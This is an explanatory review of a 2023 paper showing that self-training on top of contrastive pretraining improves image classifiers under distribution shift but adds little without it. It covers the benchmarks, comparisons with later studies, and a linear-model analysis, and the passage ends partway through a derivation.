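# Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues on combining contrastive learning and self-training under distribution shift

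## Background: two ways to learn from unlabelled data

Contrastive learning and self-training are two ways for a classifier to learn from unlabelled data. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Setlur and colleagues (2023) asked whether combining them works better than using either alone. They found that it does when the data the classifier must work on come from a different distribution than the labelled data. When both come from the same distribution, self-training adds almost nothing to contrastive learning.

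Saurabh Garg, Amrith Setlur, Zachary Lipton, Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Virginia Smith and Aditi Raghunathan, all at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the paper. Garg and Setlur are equal first authors, and Raghunathan is the last author. Garg and colleagues presented an earlier version as a poster at a workshop on spurious correlations at ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and then published the paper in the main track of another, NeurIPS 2023. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences supports Raghunathan through its AI2050 fellowships, and its *Fellows Community* page lists the paper among the outputs of her project on AI systems that work reliably outside the conditions they were developed in.

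### Distribution shift, with and without

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later has to handle. For example, in Functional Map of the World (FMoW), one of the paper's eight datasets, the task is to name the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The labelled images date from 2002 to 2013, but the classifier has to work on images from 2013 to 2016 and from 2016 to 2018. Cities and cameras change over such a period, so a classifier that does well on the older images may do worse on the newer ones. The labelled examples come from the source distribution, Pₛ, and the classifier must work on the shifted target distribution, Pₜ.

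Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) means learning a classifier for the target distribution from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Semi-supervised learning (SSL) also uses labelled and unlabelled examples, but they all come from the same distribution and only a few have labels.

The two problems are hard for different reasons. In SSL the difficulty is a shortage of labels, and with enough of them ordinary supervised training would do. In UDA even an unlimited supply of source labels may not suffice. Suppose that in the older satellite images every stadium stands beside a large car park. A classifier could recognise stadiums by their car parks and make no errors on the source, and a million more labelled images of the same kind would give it no reason to change. It would still fail on newer stadiums without car parks. (The paper's mathematical analysis turns on cues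 of this kind, which it calls spurious features.)

UDA has no determinate answer if the target can differ from the source in any way at all, so Garg and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The classes are equally common in both distributions: Pₛ(y) = Pₜ(y) for every label y. If stadiums make up 2% of the source, they make up 2% of the target.
- The best possible classifier is the same in both. For any input x, the label with the highest probability given x in the source also has the highest probability given x in the target.

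The second assumption means that the same picture should get the same label in 2017 as in 2010. Unlabelled target images alone cannot confirm either assumption. Together, the assumptions mean that one classifier could be right everywhere, and the open problem is finding it without target labels.

### The four procedures

Each classifier in the paper has two parts, a backbone Φ and a head h, and can be written as f(x) = h(Φ(x)). The backbone turns an input x into a list of numbers, called features. The head is a final linear layer that computes a score for each class from a weighted sum of those features, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The division matters because a backbone can learn from images alone, whereas a head needs labels, even if they are guessed.

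**Source-only training (ERM)** is the baseline. This is ordinary supervised learning, or empirical risk minimisation: start from random weights and adjust h and Φ together until the average loss on the n labelled examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is as small as possible. The loss ℓ is low when f gives the correct label yᵢ a high probability. ERM makes no use of unlabelled data. It does get the benefit of augmentation, meaning random alterations of an input that should not change its label. For images these include flips, crops, blanked-out patches and changes of colour.

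**Self-training (ST)** begins with a source-only classifier. The classifier labels the unlabelled examples, trains further on these pseudolabels, and repeats both steps. If the first classifier makes too many errors on the target, self-training can reinforce them, because nothing in the process identifies wrong pseudolabels. Much of the paper's later analysis concerns how good the starting point has to be.

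**Contrastive learning (CL)** uses the unlabelled data first, to pretrain the backbone. The backbone learns to give similar features to two augmentations of the same image and different features to augmentations of different images. For UDA, Garg and colleagues pretrain on the pooled unlabelled images from source and target, then train a head on the source labels. In their mathematical analysis, the backbone is frozen while the head trains. In their benchmark experiments, both train together by default.

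**Self-training over contrastive learning (STOC)** is the paper's name for contrastive pretraining followed by self-training that starts from the pretrained model. The second step adds no new data, because self-training puts pseudolabels on the same unlabelled images used to pretrain the backbone. In the mathematical analysis, self-training starts from both the backbone and the head of the CL classifier. For the benchmarks, the paper's appendix mentions only the pretrained backbone as the starting point.

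| Procedure | Backbone at the start | Use of labelled source data | Use of unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Random | Supervised training | None |
| ST | Random | Supervised training | Pseudolabels |
| CL | Contrastively pretrained | Supervised training | Pretraining |
| STOC | Contrastively pretrained | Supervised training | Pretraining, then pseudolabels |

### Self-training with FixMatch

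For the benchmark experiments Garg and colleagues needed a particular version of each method. Their self-training algorithm is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, designed for SSL. FixMatch does not wait for a finished source-only classifier before it assigns pseudolabels. It trains on labelled and unlabelled images at the same time, and it treats each unlabelled image u as follows:

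1. Alter u weakly, for instance with a flip or a small sideways shift, and run the classifier on the result.
2. Take the class with the highest probability as the pseudolabel ŷ.
3. If that probability is below a threshold τ, leave the image out for now.
4. Otherwise alter the original image again, this time strongly, and train the classifier to predict ŷ from the distorted version.

In symbols, with n labelled images xᵢ and m unlabelled images uⱼ in a batch, the loss is

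L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(weak(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + (λ/m) Σⱼ keepⱼ · ℓ(f(strong(uⱼ)), ŷⱼ),

where keepⱼ is 1 if the classifier's highest probability on weak(uⱼ) is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the weight of the unlabelled part. Sohn and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.95 on all their datasets except ImageNet.

Suppose the classifier gives a weakly altered image a 97% probability of being a stadium. The image passes the threshold, and "stadium" becomes its pseudolabel. If the classifier gives the strongly altered version only a 60% probability for that label, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51, and training pushes that probability up. An image whose highest class probability is 80% contributes nothing to the loss in this round.

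A weak alteration keeps the image easy to classify, so the pseudolabel is more likely to be right, while a strong one makes the prediction hard enough for the classifier to learn from it. Early in training, few images pass the threshold, so the unlabelled term is small. More images pass as the classifier grows more confident. The first term of the loss applies throughout training, so the true labels continue to constrain the classifier. These measures don't protect against pseudolabels that are confident but wrong, which are a particular concern when a classifier trained on source labels has to label the target.

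Garg and colleagues changed the original method by altering the labelled images strongly rather than weakly and, in the UDA experiments, by taking unlabelled images from both source and target. Unlike the original, the formula in their appendix also applies the threshold to the strongly altered image. This is probably a slip, since they say their implementation matches the original except in how it augments labelled images.

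### Contrastive pretraining with SwAV

Raghunathan and colleagues pretrained with SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* as an alternative that needs less computation than comparing images pair by pair. SwAV makes two augmentations of an image and computes the features of each, z₁ and z₂. It then compares each set of features with a list of reference vectors, or prototypes, which it learns along with the backbone. This gives a code, q₁ or q₂, which records how strongly the image belongs with each prototype. Training minimises ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁), so the features of each augmentation have to predict the code of the other. This swap gives the method its name. Minimising this loss alone could give every image the same code, so SwAV requires the images in a batch to spread equally over the prototypes,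 which also keeps the features of different images apart.

SwAV relies on cropping images to small sizes, which suits large images better than the 32-by-32-pixel ones in CIFAR-10, another of the eight datasets. For CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues instead used SimCLR, an older contrastive method that, unlike SwAV, compares images directly.

### Why the combination was an open question

There were good reasons to expect little gain from combining the two methods. Both use the same unlabelled images, and FixMatch and contrastive pretraining even use them in a similar way, since each trains a network to respond similarly to different alterations of one picture. The method applied first might already have extracted everything useful from the images.

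*How Does Contrastive Pre-training Connect Disparate Domains?*, a workshop paper, reported that standard contrastive pretraining on its own was competitive with other unsupervised domain adaptation methods on four benchmarks. Some theoretical work suggested that, under certain conditions, a classification head trained on contrastive features with source labels would transfer perfectly to the target domain, leaving self-training nothing to correct. Other theoretical work made a similar case for self-training alone.

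In neighbouring areas, however, self-training had improved models that were already pretrained. *Self-training and Pre-training are Complementary for Speech Recognition* (2020) found that pseudolabels improved speech recognisers already pretrained without labels. In object detection, *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) found that self-training on the ImageNet photographs added 2.7 points of average precision to a detector pretrained on the same photographs. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the pretraining had used ImageNet's labels, so the two steps started from different information.

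The abstract of the 2023 paper describes the combination as unexplored, which is too strong for images. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2021) had already used almost the same method for SSL in *SelfMatch*, pretraining a backbone with SimCLR and then running FixMatch. With 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10, pretraining raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.2% to 93.2%. With 4,000 labels, the gain was only 0.2 points. These figures are compatible with Garg and colleagues' finding that the combination brings little in SSL, because that finding compares the combination with pretraining alone, not with FixMatch alone.

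Others had combined the two ideas under distribution shift. In *Surprisingly Simple Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Pretraining and Consistency*, Mishra, Saenko and Saligrama (2021) first trained a backbone to predict the angle by which an image had been rotated, a task that needs no human labels. They then trained the classifier with a consistency loss similar to FixMatch's. In one test, the source was photographs, the target was sketches, and the classifier had one labelled sketch per class. With a ResNet-34, accuracy was 46.3% with neither component, 54.1% with rotation pretraining, 64.3% with the consistency loss and 68.7% with both. Using both therefore beat the consistency loss alone by 4.4 points, but by only 1.3 points when there were three labelled sketches per class. Their setting was easier than UDA, which allows no target labels, and rotation prediction is not a contrastive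 method.

*Unsupervised Contrastive Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) addresses the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Its method trains a network contrastively on the target images and then uses that network to start self-training.

Earlier image work had not compared the combination's benefit with and without distribution shift. Kim and colleagues had studied the combination without a shift, and Mishra and colleagues had studied their own combination only with one. Garg and colleagues ran ERM, ST, CL and STOC on the same eight datasets in both settings, so they could test whether the benefit of combining the methods depends on the shift.

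## Experiments on eight image benchmarks

### Datasets and training

The eight datasets that Garg and colleagues used cover several kinds of shift:

- **BREEDs** is a group of four datasets: Living17, Nonliving26, Entity13 and Entity30. They sort ImageNet photographs into broad classes, and the number in each name is the number of classes. Source and target contain different subtypes of each class. If one class were "dog", for instance, the source might contain terriers and spaniels, and the target poodles and huskies.
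- **FMoW**, the satellite-image dataset, has two targets, one for each of its later periods.
- **VisDA** has computer-generated pictures of objects as its source and two sets of real images as its targets.
- **OfficeHome** has product pictures as its source. Its three targets are art, clip art and real-world images.
- **CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10** has small images of ten classes as its source. The target consists of ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size.

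The experiments used two standard image classifiers of moderate size, ResNet-18 for BREEDs and ResNet-50 for the other benchmarks. All the networks started from random weights. Garg and colleagues avoided the common practice of starting from a network already trained on ImageNet because it would have made the effect of contrastive pretraining harder to isolate. ImageNet's labelled photographs also include the target images for BREEDs and CINIC-10, so the networks would already have trained on those images.

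Garg and colleagues trained on 80% of the images in each domain and evaluated on the other 20%. They kept the settings specific to SwAV, SimCLR and FixMatch at their recommended values, and chose the learning rate and regularisation strength by accuracy on held-out source images. Choosing these two by target accuracy would have given better results, but UDA does not allow the use of target labels.

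### Results with a distribution shift

The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent, averaged across targets for datasets with more than one. The last column gives STOC's lead, in percentage points, over the better of ST and CL on each dataset.

| Dataset | ERM | ST | CL | STOC | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.31 | 71.29 | 74.14 | 82.22 | 8.1 |
| Nonliving26 | 45.54 | 56.79 | 57.02 | 62.23 | 5.2 |
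| Entity13 | 68.32 | 77.93 | 76.58 | 81.84 | 3.9 |
| Entity30 | 55.75 | 66.37 | 66.01 | 72.00 | 5.6 |
| FMoW | 56.50 | 56.79 | 61.78 | 65.25 | 3.5 |
| VisDA | 20.91 | 38.03 | 63.49 | 70.08 | 6.6 |
| OfficeHome | 9.51 | 10.47 | 22.63 | 27.12 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.33 | 78.19 | 77.51 | 79.94 | 1.8 |
| Average | 48.90 | 56.98 | 62.39 | 67.59 | 5.2 |

STOC had the highest accuracy on all eight datasets. The abstract reports a gain of 3–8% over either method alone. This matches the results on seven datasets, where the lead was 3.5 to 8.1 points, but on CIFAR-10 the lead was only 1.8 points. The standard deviations in the appendix are at most 0.5 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain either the gains or the smaller lead on CIFAR-10.

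Contrastive learning beat self-training by 5.4 percentage points on average, but most of that gap came from VisDA and OfficeHome. On the other six datasets, the two methods were about equally good, averaging 68.8% and 67.9% respectively, and combining them still helped.

### The control without a shift

For the semi-supervised learning comparison, Garg and colleagues used only the source domain of each dataset. They kept the labels of 10% of the training images, used the whole training set as unlabelled data, and tested on held-out images from the same domain.

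| Dataset | ERM | ST | CL | STOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| Nonliving26 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Entity13 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 |
| Entity30 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 33.6 | 43.1 | 44.4 |
| VisDA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| OfficeHome | 32.0 | 32.0 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Average | 67.8 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 80.1 |

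Adding self-training to contrastive learning raised average accuracy on these benchmarks only from 79.27% to 80.06%, and no dataset gained more than 1.4 points. The combination looks even weaker when compared with the better single method. It only matched self-training alone on CIFAR-10 and did worse than ERM on VisDA.

One possible explanation is that CL already exceeded 90% on four of the datasets, leaving STOC few errors to correct. But CL reached only about 50% on OfficeHome and 43% on FMoW, and STOC still gained only 0.2 and 1.4 points on them. STOC also reduced errors by a larger share with a shift, averaging about 14% fewer than CL, compared with about 4% fewer without one. The share was larger with a shift on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

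However, OfficeHome and FMoW are weaker evidence against a ceiling than they appear. Without a shift, FixMatch did not improve on ERM on either dataset, even when trained from random weights, so its failure to improve on CL there may have more to do with FixMatch than with what contrastive pretraining had already learned.

The BREEDs datasets are a better test because self-training clearly worked on them. Without a shift (SSL), it added an average of 7.9 points to ERM's accuracy but only 0.9 to CL's. With a shift (UDA), it added 10.6 points to ERM's and 6.1 to CL's. Contrastive pretraining therefore made self-training largely redundant in SSL but not in UDA. A ceiling on accuracy could explain part of this difference, though CL still misclassified about 15% of the images in Nonliving26 and Entity30.

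The two comparisons also differ in more than the shift. The UDA classifiers had all the source labels, while the SSL classifiers had a tenth of them, and the two groups were tested in different domains. On FMoW, CL scored 62% on later images with all the labels and only 43% on images from the source period with a tenth of them, so the number of labels can matter more than the shift. A cleaner experiment would vary one factor at a time, such as by running UDA with 10% of the source labels. The main text mentions SSL tests with other proportions of labels, but the appendix it cites has results only for 10%. There is good evidence that the combination helps much more in a typical UDA problem than in a typical SSL problem, but the evidence that the shift alone makes the difference is less conclusive.

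### Pretraining without target images

Garg and colleagues pretrained on the pooled source and target images, and separately on source images alone, to test whether contrastive pretraining worked as well without target images. Self-training still used images from both domains.

| Target accuracy (%) | CL, source images only | STOC, source images only | CL, both domains | STOC, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
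| Living17 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 82.6 |
| FMoW | 53.9 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 33.3 | 42.7 | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| OfficeHome | 21.7 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average of all eight | 54.1 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 67.6 |

(These figures come from the appendix and differ slightly from those in the main table.)

Without target images in pretraining, STOC's average fell by about 7 points, to 60.4%. This is close to the 62.5% that CL reached without self-training but with target images in pretraining. Garg and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on target images and does not come from the contrastive objective alone.

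The results differed widely between datasets. Leaving the target images out of pretraining did the most harm on VisDA, where STOC fell from 70.1% to 42.7%, presumably because a backbone that has only seen computer-generated pictures hasn't learned what the objects look like in real ones. On FMoW, pretraining on the older images alone gave worse results than no pretraining. On OfficeHome and CIFAR-10, by contrast, the target images made little difference to CL. On six of the eight datasets, STOC with source-only pretraining did slightly better than CL with both domains. The two steps can therefore partly substitute for each other, since either can bring in information from the target. But self-training could not make up for the missing images on VisDA, where the two domains look least alike.

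### Better features and better transfer

STOC could beat the other methods because its backbone produces better features, or because its head uses the features better on the target. Garg and colleagues separated these two explanations with linear probes. They froze each trained backbone, trained new linear heads on its features, and measured each head's accuracy on the target.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained one linear head on labelled target images and another on labelled source images. UDA does not allow training on target labels, but the first head is useful as a diagnostic because it measures the best target accuracy that a linear head can get from the features. The gap between the two heads' target accuracies measures how much accuracy is lost in the move from source to target. For example, if the target-trained head scored 80% and the source-trained head 65%, the features would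 be good enough for 80%, and 15 points would be lost in transfer.

Averaged over the datasets, target-trained heads were about 14 points more accurate on the contrastively pretrained backbones (CL and STOC) than on the others (ERM and ST). Self-training changed the accuracy of these heads only slightly. It mainly improved the accuracy of source-trained heads, both with and without contrastive pretraining. Contrastive pretraining thus seems to improve the features, while self-training seems to improve how well a head transfers from source to target.

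A significant gap remained between the two kinds of head even on contrastive features. This gap is evidence against the suggestion in earlier theory that a head trained on source labels would transfer perfectly.

The 14-point difference is also relevant to a debate about ordinary supervised training (ERM). Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argued in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM may already learn features good enough for a shifted distribution. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made a related case in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. If the features are already good enough, most further improvement would come from changing the head. The probes indicate that unlabelled target images can improve the features considerably, at least for networks trained from random weights. Retraining the head may still help, since self-training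 owed most of its benefit to better transfer. The published probe results are averages, so datasets such as VisDA, where pretraining helped enormously, may account for much of the difference.

### Limits of the design

All eight datasets consist of images, and both networks are of moderate size. The experiments include only one self-training algorithm and two contrastive ones, so they cannot show whether the result holds for other methods of either kind. The tables also leave out other approaches to domain adaptation, such as adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. *How Does Contrastive Pre-training Connect Disparate Domains?* had compared contrastive pretraining with such methods, but did not include its combination with self-training. The results therefore show that STOC outperforms its own components, but not whether it outperforms the best alternatives.

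STOC also takes more computation, because it runs self-training after pretraining. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest merging the two steps in future work. They did not report results for CL or ST alone with the same total computation as STOC, so training longer with one method might achieve some of the gain.

Starting from random weights made the comparison cleaner but less like current practice. In *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared SSL methods with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The pretrained models generally did better when labels were scarce, except on images with low resolution or no clear semantic structure. For many applications, it would now be more useful to know whether combining contrastive learning and self-training still helps when starting from a large pretrained model.

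### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison of ERM, ST, CL and STOC, with or without large pretrained models, but several studies have tested parts of it.

The benefit of pretraining varies a great deal between tasks. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) compared, on two tasks, ERM with fine-tuning after SwAV pretraining. For tumour detection in tissue images from new hospitals, pretraining raised target accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%. For animal identification in photographs from new camera traps, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, rose only from 30.4 to 31.2, a difference within the margin of error.

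Qu and Xie attribute the difference to the augmentations. Cropping and recolouring may make tumour images from different hospitals look alike, but they cannot make a savannah look like a rainforest. Their measurements support this, but only narrowly. In theory, contrastive features transfer well if augmentation makes images that differ in both class and domain look alike less often than images that differ in only one. The tumour data met this condition. The animal data just missed it, with a similarity of 0.076 for pairs that differed in both and 0.071 for pairs that differed only in class. Another explanation is that the backbone for the animal task was pretrained on ImageNet rather than on camera-trap images. Garg and colleagues' results with source-only pretraining suggest that this could matter just as much.

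Qu and Xie fine-tuned pretrained models with augmentations designed for the shift, such as pasting animals onto backgrounds from other cameras. This raised the F1 score on the animal task to 36.9. The same augmentations without pretraining reached 36.1, so most of the gain came from the augmentations. Like self-training, fine-tuning with these augmentations improves on pretraining alone, but it requires knowing how the target differs from the source. Qu and Xie did not test self-training on top of a pretrained model.

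Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also got mixed results from pretraining. They combined contrastive learning on pooled source and target images with adversarial training, then trained a classifier on the frozen features. Starting from random weights, their ResNet did better than ERM in all six tests on Office-31, a dataset of office objects, but worse in all six on OfficeHome, where Garg and colleagues found a clear benefit from contrastive pretraining. The adversarial training and frozen features may explain the difference.

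The idea that self-training benefits from a good starting point has better support. In *MC-PanDA++*, Martinović, Šarić and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of labelling every pixel in street scenes and separating the individual objects. They found that their self-training method worked better from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet without labels than from the same type of backbone pretrained with labels, even on the much larger version of ImageNet. The label-free pretraining used DINO, a relative of SwAV. A good start did not always keep self-training stable, and they still needed safeguards that give less weight to doubtful pseudolabels. *ICM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from putting DINOv3, a newer and larger model of this kind, into an existing adaptation method for driving scenes.

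These backbones were pretrained on large general collections of images, whereas STOC pretrains on the source and target images. That difference may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the SSL control. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that large pretrained vision models benefit from self-training in SSL, provided the method suits them. The unlabelled images can contain new information for such models, whereas the backbone in Garg and colleagues' SSL experiments had already trained on all the unlabelled images it was given.

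Applying STOC's first step to a large pretrained model could make it worse. *Mine-JEPA* (2026), a study of mine detection in sonar images, found that further training DINOv3 on unlabelled sonar images lowered its score from 0.810 to 0.706. A backbone with more modest ImageNet pretraining improved with the same training and eventually reached 0.820. Unlike STOC's first step, this training was not contrastive, and the study covers only one unusual domain.

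There is little evidence from outside vision. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) combined a contrastive loss with pseudolabels to classify the sentiment of texts. For FinBERT, a language model specialised in finance, the contrastive loss was the most useful component, raising the F1 score by 0.076. Training used pseudolabels only in the last two of five rounds, alongside two other adaptation losses, so the experiment cannot isolate what self-training adds to contrastive learning.

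## Mathematical analysis of each method alone

To explain the benchmark results, Garg and colleagues built a mathematical model simple enough that they could calculate what each method learns. They replaced images with short lists of numbers and deep networks with linear maps. They also assumed unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled data, so any errors come from the distribution shift and not from a shortage of examples.

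### The model

There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x has an invariant part with d_in coordinates and a spurious part with d_sp coordinates:

- **The invariant part** follows the same distribution in both domains. Its mean is γyw*, where w* is a fixed direction of length 1 and γ is the strength of the signal. It has noise of variance σ_in² in every direction except along w*.
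- **The spurious part in the source** equals y in every coordinate.
- **The spurious part in the target** is pure noise. Each coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_sp.

In the earlier satellite example, the invariant part would be the shape of the stadium and the spurious part would be the car park. There is no noise along w*, so a classifier that uses only that direction is right on every example in both domains.

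Only two directions help to predict the label: w_in, which is w* extended to the whole input, and w_sp, which weights all the spurious coordinates equally. Let a linear classifier put weight α on w_in and β on w_sp. On the target, its score multiplied by the true label is αγ + βσ_sp·z, where z is a standard normal variable. The classifier is right when this is positive, so

target accuracy = G(αγ / (βσ_sp)),

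where G(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For a given problem, accuracy on the target therefore depends only on the ratio α/β.

The paper's running example, Example 1, uses γ = 0.5, σ_sp² = 1, σ_in² = 0.05, d_in = 5 and d_sp = 20. With these values, accuracy is G(0.5·α/β), and a classifier needs about 3.3 times as much weight on the invariant direction as on the spurious one to reach 95% accuracy.

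### Source-only training

Multiplying any source example's score by its label gives αγ + β√d_sp. Any positive α and β classify the whole source correctly, so the labels give no reason to prefer the invariant direction. For weights with a fixed norm, the training loss is lowest when α and β are in the ratio γ to √d_sp, so ERM relies on each direction in proportion to its strength in the source.

In Example 1 these strengths are 0.5 and 4.47, so α/β is 0.11. Target accuracy is G(γ²/(√d_sp·σ_sp)) = G(0.056), or 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

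### Why self-training strengthens the dominant direction

Self-training in the model is simpler than FixMatch. It starts from the ERM classifier, then repeatedly labels the target inputs, takes one small gradient step on those pseudolabels and rescales the weights to length 1. It uses no augmentations or confidence threshold, and it uses the source labels only to train the ERM classifier.

The loss for a score s and a label y is exp(−ys). A pseudolabel always has the same sign as the score, so the loss becomes exp(−|s|). Training can reduce this loss only by moving scores away from zero, whether or not their signs are correct.

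If the spurious direction dominates, the scores are mostly noise, and almost half have the wrong sign. Increasing the spurious weight β spreads the scores out and moves nearly all of them further from zero. Increasing α moves the correctly labelled examples away from zero but the wrongly labelled ones towards it, and these effects almost cancel. Increasing β therefore lowers the self-training loss more than increasing α does.

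If the invariant direction dominates, nearly every score has the correct sign, so a larger α lowers the loss on nearly every example. The spurious noise moves about half the scores towards zero and the rest away from it. Because the loss is convex on each side of zero, it rises more for the first half than it falls for the second, so training reduces β.

The update equations also show that from a poor start, when the invariant weight α is small, α grows in proportion to γ² and the spurious weight β grows in proportion to σ_sp². In Example 1, γ² is 0.25 and σ_sp² is 1, so β grows four times as fast as α, and rescaling then shrinks α. If γ were at least as large as σ_sp, α could catch up even from a poor start.

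The formal theorem in the paper's appendix gives two conditions:

- If σ_sp ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ_sp), self-training ends with all its weight on the spurious direction and 50% accuracy on the target.
- If γ ≥ σ_sp, it ends with all its weight on the invariant direction and 100% accuracy.

The main text gives the first condition's bound on γ as 1/(2σ_sp). The two versions agree at σ_sp = 1, where Example 1 lies on the boundary. In that example, self-training lowers ERM's accuracy from 52.2% to 50%. The theorem does not cover values between the two conditions, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their failure condition is loose. In their simulations, self-training switched abruptly from failure to success as γ/σ_sp increased, while ERM and CL improved gradually.

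In Example 1, self-training on the raw inputs makes the classifier worse unless its starting accuracy is above about 92%, which corresponds to α/β ≈ 2.8. The paper does not report this threshold, which comes from solving its update equations numerically.

### Earlier and later work on self-training

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same update rule. They proved that self-training removes practically all reliance on spurious features if the initial classifier is reasonably accurate on the target and does not rely on those features too much. Their proof allows a much wider range of distributions for the invariant part. (The 2023 paper's reference list gives a different article by another Chen, but its description fits this one.)

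Garg and colleagues object that ordinary source training does not provide such a start when the spurious correlation is strong. Their Example 1 is far outside the range of Chen and colleagues' earlier theorem, which requires the spurious features to contribute very little variance to the target scores. Chen and colleagues suggest 0.03 as a workable upper limit, while the variance for the ERM classifier in Example 1 is 0.99. The two results are compatible because they describe the same process from different starting points.

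Chen and colleagues also recognised that self-training could fail. In their experiment with coloured handwritten digits, colour was correlated with the digit in the source images but random in the target images. When the colour matched the digit in 95% of source images, self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it matched in 97%, self-training lowered target accuracy from 72% to 67%. A small increase in the spurious correlation reversed the effect, as the model's tipping point would suggest.

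They also showed that good initial accuracy may not be enough. Suppose most predictions on target examples are already correct and very confident, but a few are uncertain. The confident examples have almost no loss, so they hardly affect training, while the uncertain ones can still increase the spurious weight. This cannot happen in Garg and colleagues' model, where the invariant signal is equally strong in every example.

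Other theories treat self-training as a search for a classifier that gives all augmentations of an input the same label. They describe the best solution to that problem, not the steps that lead to it. Garg and colleagues argue that this leaves out a practical difficulty, because correct labels may not spread far in a limited number of steps if the augmentations that link labelled to unlabelled examples are rare.

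More recent work also finds that pseudolabels are risky under spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on three benchmarks with spurious correlations and very little unlabelled target data. Most existing methods adapted poorly to the target, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of pseudolabel methods to early errors that spread during training, though having so little target data may also have contributed.

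Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a related case in which a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's pseudolabels. With enough pseudolabels, the strong model always improves on the weaker one if a minority group makes up the same share of the labelled and unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and may disappear. Retraining the strong model on the examples it is most confident about then helps. The theory does not describe self-training directly, because the pseudolabels come from a different model, but in this case too their value depends on how far the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data.

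### What contrastive pretraining learns

For the mathematical analysis, Garg and colleagues replace SwAV with Barlow Twins, a method closely related to contrastive learning whose solution they can write down exactly. For two augmentations a and a′ of the same input, the backbone Φ minimises

E‖Φa − Φa′‖², subject to E[(Φa)(Φa)ᵀ] = I.

The first expression makes the features of the two augmentations similar. The constraint makes the features uncorrelated and gives each the same average size, so the backbone cannot map every input to zero.

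An augmentation multiplies each coordinate by its own random number between 0 and 1. It treats invariant and spurious coordinates alike, because in practice nobody knows which are which. If it altered only the spurious coordinates, even ERM could learn a good target classifier.

Let Σ_A be the covariance of the augmented inputs, and Σ̃ the covariance that remains after averaging over all augmentations of each input. For a single feature φ, the quantity to minimise is 2(φᵀΣ_Aφ − φᵀΣ̃φ). The constraint fixes the first term at 1, so the best feature maximises φᵀΣ̃φ. This is the share of the feature's variance that comes from differences between inputs and not from the random scaling. With k features, the solution is

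Φ = U_kᵀ Σ_A^(−1/2),

where the columns of U_k are the k eigenvectors of Σ_A^(−1/2) Σ̃ Σ_A^(−1/2) with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the share of variance for one feature.

The proofs assume that w* weights all the invariant coordinates equally. Under that assumption, the formulas give the following for Example 1 when pretraining uses both domains:

| Feature | Share of variance that survives augmentation | Weight on w_in relative to w_sp |
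|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 1.35 |
| Second | 79% | 8.3, with opposite sign |
| All others | 63% or less | No weight on either |

Pretraining therefore keeps both useful directions. It keeps the spurious direction because all 20 of its coordinates have the same sign in the source. Scaling them by different amounts never changes that sign, and much of the random variation averages out over so many coordinates. But the second feature is almost entirely invariant. The paper's main theorem on pretraining shows the same pattern when the target noise is large, with one feature remaining a mixture and the other weighted strongly towards the invariant direction.

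### Why the classifier improves but remains poor

In the source, the first feature separates the classes much more widely than the second, so in Example 1 a head trained on source labels gives the first feature about 13 times as much weight. The head barely uses the second feature, which would be more useful on the target.

In terms of the original inputs, the resulting classifier points along Σ_A⁻¹μ_S, where μ_S is the mean of the source inputs with y = +1. Working this out from the paper's formulas gives

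α/β = (γ/√d_sp) × (2σ_sp²/3 + 1/6) / (γ²(1/2 + 1/(3d_in)) + σ_in²(1 − 1/d_in)/3).

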